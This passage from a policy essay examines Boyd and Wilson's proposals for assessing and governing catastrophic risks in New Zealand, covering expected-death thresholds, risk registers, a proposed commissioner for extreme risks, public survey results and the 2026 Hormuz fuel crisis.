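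The yearly toll varies widely, though. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* gives 15,082 deaths worldwide for 2020, whereas the earthquakes of February 2023 killed 48,448 people in Türkiye alone. The toll also depends on which deaths count as ordinary. In *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk*, Boyd (2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 489,000 heat deaths a year, most of which disaster statistics miss. Pandemics are in most registers too, and one as deadly as Covid-19 each century would add 270,000 deaths to the yearly average.

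| What counts as the ordinary toll | Deaths a year | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters in 2020 | 15,082 | 1 in 544,000 |
| Disasters, round figure | 50,000 | 1 in 164,000 |
| Disasters and heat | about 539,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Disasters, heat and a Covid-sized pandemic each century | about 809,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Published estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, gives three models of the risk of extinction from biological threats. Converted to yearly figures, the highest estimate ranges from one in 200,000 to one in 5,000, which is above the lowest threshold and spans the others. The other two reach at most about one in 700,000 and one in 1.25 million, below every threshold in the table. Under those two models, engineered or natural disease would be expected to kill more people than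 ordinary disasters only if one also counts outbreaks that some people survive.

The case for including nuclear war is stronger, whether or not it could cause extinction. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper in *Risk Analysis*, estimates that a civilisation that keeps its nuclear weapons on high alert faces a yearly hazard of between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The estimate concerns the survival of civilisation, not human extinction, and the paper finds that the danger seems to have fallen since the Cold War. But even at a yearly chance of one in 1,000, a war that killed 50 million people would average 50,000 deaths a year, the same as the yearly toll from disasters.

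The threshold may be even lower for a government comparing risks to its own citizens. In a country of five million where disasters kill ten people in an average year, the break-even probability is one in 500,000. The OECD reports that disaster deaths in the countries it tracks have generally declined in recent decades. As ordinary hazards become less deadly, extreme ones make up more of the remaining danger, even if they have not become more likely.

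### Guesses, politics and hidden values

One objection is that the probabilities of existential risks are guesses, and multiplying a guess by eight billion gives a large number with little evidence behind it. Boyd and Wilson reply that familiar risks are uncertain too, and they cite examples from Kohler. He found that in 2015 the Swiss put the yearly chance of a particular severe solar storm at one in 80, and in 2020 they put it at one in 1,700. For volcanoes, the Swiss figure was one in 70,000 and the British one was between one in 20 and one in four, though the two countries were probably assessing different kinds of eruption.

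Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason for leaving a risk out, but some risks are much more uncertain than others. The two Swiss solar estimates differ by a factor of about 21, while the lowest and highest figures in the 2017 biosecurity paper differ by a factor of 12,500. A ranking by expected harm would put the least reliable numbers at the top and encourage readers to take them as seriously as the rest. But a cut-off has the same weakness, as Hilton points out, because officials must guess a risk's probability to exclude it.

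Boyd has moved towards planning that depends less on these numbers. In his 2026 conference report, he favours asking which vital functions, such as food, fuel and electricity, could fail and how to keep them going. A country that can feed itself without imports is better off after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or a pandemic, regardless of which is most likely. Officials would still need rough probabilities to decide how much to spend.

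In 2012, the security scholars Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty objected that national risk registers present political choices about security as if they were science. Adding extinction to a register might make this worse, since few people could challenge the experts' figures. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a similar criticism of the study of existential risk, arguing that abstract definitions and tools often hide moral assumptions that influence which dangers researchers put first and what policies they recommend. The later book version warns that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good.

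They mainly criticise a set of beliefs that gives enormous weight to future people and to a technologically advanced posthuman future. Boyd and Wilson count only people now alive, so much of the criticism does not apply to the 2023 paper. But expected deaths are not a neutral measure either. The method treats 100 certain deaths as equal to a one in ten million chance of a billion deaths, and many people would not. It also ignores who dies and whether they helped create the danger.

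Boyd and Wilson largely accept this. They call national risk assessments "a social construction" and want citizens and outside experts to examine the assumptions first, then the evidence, then the priorities. They propose a free interactive tool with separate parts for experts and the public, and outline a first component in which users could explore the risks and see how different assumptions change the assessment. Boyd has since added that officials cannot wait until after an assessment to consult people, because values shape the assessment from the start.

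Such a tool would be well suited to choosing a time horizon or discount rate, since no expert can say how much a death in 50 years ought to count. It would help less with the probabilities, on which the case for including existential risks mostly rests. Estimating those is a job for the experts Boyd and Wilson also want to involve, and the experts disagree.

### What governments and researchers have done since

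Britain has changed its practice in ways that address some of these criticisms. Officials now reassess risks continually, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), an article from the business continuity institute BCI, counts 89 risks in that edition. The 2026 guide allows for an unknown "disease X" and gives a pandemic a likelihood of 5–25%, with up to half the population falling ill, a far more severe scenario than one with 100 deaths.

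The government has also addressed the register's short horizon by splitting the work between two documents. The minister Dan Jarvis explained in a written parliamentary answer, *Climate Change* (2025), that the register covers sudden emergencies likely in the next two to five years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium-term and long-term risks, from security to the environment. This is an improvement for slow dangers like Q, but a super-eruption could still be left out of both documents because it is sudden but very unlikely within five years. The register also isn't designed for the public debate that Boyd and Wilson want, since the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is aimed at businesses, voluntary organisations and others who plan for emergencies.

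The United States came closest to what Boyd and Wilson had in mind. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It also called for plans to supply basic necessities after a catastrophe. They praised the law as world-leading and saw no good reason why other countries could not copy it.

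The two agencies turned to a research centre run by RAND, which assessed the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes (RAND, 2024). Its researchers considered damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capability as well as deaths, which partly answers the complaint that counting only deaths hides other values. *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, notes that the researchers did not identify climate change as an existential risk. The assessment shows that a government can examine these dangers without unusual methods, although such a report does not by itself give anyone the money or the duty to act.

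Researchers have cited the 2023 paper mainly for the gap it describes. In *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), McLaughlin and Beck cite it for the point that national risk assessments have overlooked global catastrophic risks, but they do not test its rankings or use its method. They propose that governments track "inclusive wealth", the combined value of a country's physical, human and natural capital. Between 1990 and 2014, inclusive wealth per person fell in 51 of 137 countries, while GDP per person fell in only 23. The measure could show that a growing economy is using up the forests and soils it depends on, but it would not warn of an asteroid or a nuclear war.

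## Which institutions do they propose, and has New Zealand acted?

Somebody would still have to act on a better risk register. In their 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson listed seven problems that stop governments from dealing with extreme risks, and for each one proposed a feature that a new public body should have.

The body has to anticipate risks, because governments favour the near term and prepare for the previous disaster. For example, it might pay independent experts to look for flaws in existing plans, which could have shown how little New Zealand's influenza plan would help against a coronavirus. It has to aggregate risk assessments, because departments assess their own risks in different ways and somebody must compare the results. It also has to coordinate departments, businesses and other countries, none of which has enough reason to act alone.

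It should also be apolitical, since work on an alarming scenario may not get approval if officials worry about how it would look once released. It should be transparent so that outsiders can find mistakes, and adaptive because technology changes the risks while institutions tend to defend their old procedures. Finally, it should be accountable, with a named leader who answers for the work.

Some of these features conflict. A body close to the prime minister can compare risks across government and have its advice heard, but it is also exposed to politics. Most of the options Boyd and Wilson considered trade some influence for independence, or the reverse.

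### Why a commissioner?

These are the main six of the eight options they assessed. DPMC is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which runs the national risk register.

| Option | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in DPMC | Already exists, close to the prime minister | Secretive, and open to political use |
| Parliamentary commissioner | Independent, with wide powers and one subject | Governments can ignore the advice |
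| Select committee of MPs | Part of Parliament, can hold inquiries | Political, and MPs have made poor use of experts |
| Commission, like the one on climate change | Independent, with a legal duty to report | Outside the core of government, which can ignore it |
| Auditor-General | Already exists, with wide powers, and reports to Parliament | Risk would be one task among many |
| Ministry for the Future | Brings many experts together | Its minister could constrain it |

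Boyd and Wilson proposed a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would work with a select committee. They modelled the role on New Zealand's existing commissioner for the environment. The commissioner would work only on extreme risks and, as an officer of Parliament, would be interrupted less by elections. The commissioner could also help departments with their long-term insights briefings, which are reports on future risks and opportunities that a 2020 law requires every three years.

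Boyd and Wilson admit that governments sometimes ignore the environment commissioner. This is a serious weakness in their plan, because they complained that nobody is responsible for acting on these risks, and a commissioner would be responsible only for advising. They also criticise a commission for being too far from the centre of government, although a commissioner would be just as far away. They rate the commissioner higher largely because the office "could satisfy the required features by design", but Parliament could write the same features into the law for a commission.

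An independent office can also be abolished. Robert Muldoon's government abolished New Zealand's Commission for the Future soon after it published a report on nuclear disaster in 1982. Boyd and Wilson therefore want a law that guarantees the new office's funding and requires regular reports. In a 2023 infrastructure submission, Boyd and colleagues propose what is probably a better remedy, a law requiring the government to assess national risks publicly and fix the gaps it finds. Ministers could still do this badly, but a commissioner could then report that they had broken the law, which would be harder to ignore than advice.

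Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to the prime minister, and Anne Bardsley preferred the Auditor-General. Their 2021 report, *Uncertain but Inevitable*, called for outside review of the national risk register and more accountability for it, according to Boyd and Wilson. Boyd and Wilson agreed with much of this but thought the focus on "inevitable" risks was too narrow because it left out AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology. They also feared that an office built for auditing would give extreme risks too little attention.

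That worry is fair for new dangers, which auditors are not trained to imagine, but much of New Zealand's trouble has been with dangers that officials already knew about. An auditor is well suited to checking whether a department has a plan and has tested it, and could start without waiting for Parliament to create an office. So Gluckman and Bardsley's option looks better as a first step than Boyd and Wilson allow, even if a specialist would do more in the long run.

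### Can a small country make a difference?

Before they proposed a commissioner, Boyd and Wilson (2020) asked in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* for a specialist unit, perhaps inside DPMC, the foreign ministry or the business ministry. It would employ AI engineers, historians, social scientists and ethicists, turn foreign research into advice for New Zealand, and run exercises to find gaps in the law. They suggested spending about $25 million, or 0.01% of GDP, on AI and other catastrophic risks in the first year. This is about a thousandth of the NZ$26 billion that their 2018 calculation would have allowed.

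The article covers six dangers: the erosion of democracy, totalitarianism, armed conflict, AI combined with other threats such as engineered viruses, AI that matches or exceeds human ability, and risks nobody has thought of yet. Boyd and Wilson considered human-level AI "not particularly pressing", and cited a survey estimate of a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040. That judgement now looks poor, though their advice to agree in advance on which signals should prompt earlier action has held up much better.

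They also accepted that monitoring military AI and biotechnology might require some intrusive surveillance, and called this ironic because they thought AI could lead to totalitarianism through surveillance. They did not say in the article who would oversee the people conducting it, which leaves their proposal open to the objection that protecting humanity could concentrate power.

Boyd and Wilson argue that a country of five million people can still do something about threats like AI and nuclear war. Every catastrophe has to start somewhere and then spread, they say, and New Zealand can work on both stages. It can prevent biological or agricultural disasters that might begin at home, and prepare to withstand catastrophes that begin elsewhere. It can also influence other countries, as it did with its anti-nuclear policy and the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content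 online that followed the 2019 mosque attacks.

The diplomatic part of this reply is weaker. New Zealand helped start a campaign in both cases, but its anti-nuclear policy did not make any nuclear power disarm. The later proposals concentrate on preparing to survive, which is more convincing because it depends mostly on New Zealand's own decisions.

### From separate hazards to shared consequences

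By 2025 Boyd and Wilson were focusing less on which catastrophe might happen than on the effects many of them would have on New Zealand. Hazards as different as a nuclear war, a huge eruption near Asian ports and a failure of satellite navigation could each stop shipping to the country. They conclude that New Zealand's main weakness is its vulnerability to a loss of trade. New Zealand grows plenty of food, yet its farms need imported fuel, machinery and spare parts.

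They borrow a "stress–trigger–crisis" model to explain why a shock might spread. Slow pressures such as great-power rivalry, climate change or dependence on a few food exporters weaken the world's systems, and a sudden event then makes them fail. Their list of 14 such pressures, taken from Canada's Cascade Institute, is so broad that almost any policy, from banning forever chemicals to reducing inequality, could count as catastrophe prevention. The proposals that follow from the loss of trade are more useful.

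They want the law to define basic needs, such as water, food, energy, transport and communications, and to guarantee a minimum supply throughout a global catastrophe. This would require "Plan B" infrastructure that works when the normal systems fail, such as local biofuel plants, ships that can carry goods between the islands, and backup communications. The 2023 submission distinguishes this from making existing infrastructure more resilient, for example by strengthening a port. If no foreign ships are coming, the country may need things it does not have, such as a biofuel refinery.

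Boyd and Wilson do not say what the guarantee would cost, and guaranteeing supplies "indefinitely" in any catastrophe could be very expensive. Without a cost estimate, nobody can tell whether the money would be better spent on hospitals.

Boyd and Wilson also suggest a chief risk officer, and write as if the role were interchangeable with a commissioner's. They compare both to the "third line of defence" in a company. The first line is the managers who handle risks, the second is a specialist team that oversees them, and the third is the independent auditors who check the work. In most companies, though, a chief risk officer belongs to the second line, inside the organisation. Coordinating New Zealand's preparations and criticising them are different jobs, and the country may well need a separate person for each.

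### What the public supports

Kerr and colleagues surveyed 1,012 New Zealand adults in 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. They found that 66% supported specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and 60% supported a commission or agency to monitor these risks and report on them. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Boyd and Wilson summarise support for institutional reforms as 56–63%.

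The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the majorities are unlikely to be due to chance. Older, richer or better-educated people were more supportive, and trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support. Political orientation made little difference, which is encouraging for an institution that has to outlast changes of government.

The survey shows that a politician who proposed such a body would probably not face much public hostility, but not that people would give up anything for it. Kerr and colleagues accept that they still need to learn how people weigh catastrophe planning against other demands, and recommend citizens' assemblies for this. The 60% support for an agency also leaves open whether it should be a commissioner, a commission or a unit in DPMC. Two of the three researchers had been campaigning for such a body for years, so a survey by somebody else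 would be useful. DPMC commissions its own surveys of how the public perceives national risks, the fourth of which is Ipsos' *2026 National Risks Public Survey* (2026).

### The register and the briefing

In 2021 New Zealand's national risk register was secret, though Boyd and Wilson understood that it held 42 risks. They argued that a democratic government should publish most of its register, apart from details that would expose security weaknesses, because a government that has announced a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it.

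In a revised reply to an Official Information Act request, DPMC (2023) released the scenarios and much of the annexes from a 2018 draft risk report, but still withheld some parts on security grounds. By May 2024, DPMC had a public web page about the register and its 42 risks.

In August 2025 officials published a draft briefing on long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson praised its emphasis on acting before disasters, but objected that it dealt mainly with familiar local hazards and left out war, the omission that worried them most. The final version, DPMC and Ministry for the Environment's *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), came out that November. It lists 14 hazards and 11 security threats from the register, and has a new passage on eruptions as large as Tambora in 1815. Officials expect such an eruption once or twice per thousand years and warn that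 it could cause crop failures and disrupt trade worldwide.

Boyd and Wilson called the final version "substantially better" and gave the officials credit. They had asked for a public register, more on the country's strengths, attention to basic needs and a larger role for citizens, and the final version partly meets each request. Their submission may have helped, though others also sent comments.

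The briefing also contains figures that support their main argument about rare disasters. Multiplying the official death tolls by the official frequencies gives:

| Event | Frequency | Deaths in New Zealand | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 1 in 200 years | 375,000–450,000 | 1,875–2,250 |
| Milder pandemic | 1 in 25 years | 15,000–27,000 | 600–1,080 |
| Large tsunami | 1 in 500 years | 33,000 | 66 |

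The pandemic figures are based on no effort to limit the spread, so they are too high for a country that would close its border. By these figures, the severe pandemic is one-eighth as likely as the milder one, but its expected toll is about twice as high, and about thirty times that of the tsunami.

The briefing lists armed conflict, AI and other threats but analyses only hazards. Long-term insights briefings are not government policy, so this one does not commit ministers to anything. DPMC records that Parliament's Environment Committee examined it in February 2026.

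### The 2026 fuel crisis

American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 began a conflict that soon closed the Strait of Hormuz. Boyd and Wilson's *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) describes petrol reaching NZ$3 a litre within days and some stations running out. New Zealand imports almost all its refined fuel. According to official figures cited in Samoa News Hub's *NZ fuel stocks hold but the supply chain remains exposed* (2026), 70% came from Singapore and South Korea in 2023, and importers must hold at least 28 days' supply of petrol and 21 days' supply of diesel.

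The government had published a fuel security plan only the previous November. It now drew up a phased response whose later phases could prioritise emergency services, freight and food supplies, according to investingLive's *New Zealand prepares fuel contingency plan as Hormuz risks threaten supply*. It also relaxed fuel standards so that importers could buy from more places. In April the country had 55 days of petrol and 44 of diesel, according to The Spinoff's *One more chance for New Zealand to kick its oil habit*. New Zealand and Singapore then agreed not to restrict exports to each other in a crisis. Dodd (2026), in *How should NZ boost its fuel security?*, points out that New Zealand still depends heavily on fuel refined and stored overseas.

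Boyd and Wilson complain that the government waited until the crisis began to measure how much fuel essential services use, rank critical users, inform the public and ask outsiders for solutions. All four would have been cheap to do earlier, so this criticism is stronger than saying the country should have built a refinery.

There is also some evidence that departments did not share what they knew. In reply to an information request, the defence force said that between June 2025 and February 2026 neither it nor the defence ministry had assessed the risk of a Hormuz closure (NZDF 2026). Yet Boyd says that the foreign ministry modelled this scenario in July 2025. If both are right, this is a good example of the failure to aggregate that he and Wilson described in 2021.

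The crisis was still much milder than the disasters Boyd and Wilson have in mind. Envisory's *Fuel supply disruption scenario analysis*, which the business ministry published, suggests that the closure might eventually cut world supply by 10%, and that New Zealand's firms should be able to keep paying for diesel because the country is fairly rich. Wealth would not help if no tankers were sailing, and for that case Boyd and Wilson estimate that stocks in the country could last about 160 days if only essential services could use them.

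### A vulnerability register

Boyd and Wilson responded to the crisis by proposing a National Vulnerability Register, which would list what the country's critical systems depend on, regardless of what might cause a disruption. It would accompany the list of protective measures they had already called for, ideally with a cost for each. Suppose that five unrelated events each have a 1% chance per year of cutting off fuel. The register would show a single risk of nearly 5%, which is much harder to dismiss than the five small risks on a list of hazards. Boyd and Wilson also want officials to ask after every crisis how it could have been worse, as well as whether the country coped.

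This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but hazards still have to be studied. Somebody has to estimate those five probabilities, and a 10% shortage for six months calls for different preparations from a total loss for a year. Publishing the register would also be riskier than publishing a list of hazards such as earthquakes, because a detailed account of which cables and depots New Zealand cannot do without could help an enemy. Boyd and Wilson accepted in 2021 that such details might have to stay secret, but they have not explained how much of a vulnerability register the public could see.

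The government has kept its list of hazards and threats. In 2026 DPMC counted 28 national risks, apparently treating critical infrastructure as four of them. Each has a short description and at least one lead agency, but no likelihood or estimate of harm. The list includes major trade disruption, so officials recognise what Boyd and Wilson consider the country's main weakness. The entry for armed conflict concentrates on wars to which New Zealand chooses to send forces, which would leave out a nuclear war between other countries. The entry on new technology mentions AI as a tool for cyberattacks and disinformation, but not the possibility that people could lose control of it.

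The business ministry is the lead agency for energy disruption, which partly answers Boyd's complaint that nobody was responsible. Several boards of departmental chief executives oversee the work on national risks. DPMC's account of these arrangements includes neither a commissioner nor a chief risk officer, so the officials who prepare for a catastrophe are still largely the ones who judge whether the preparations are good enough.
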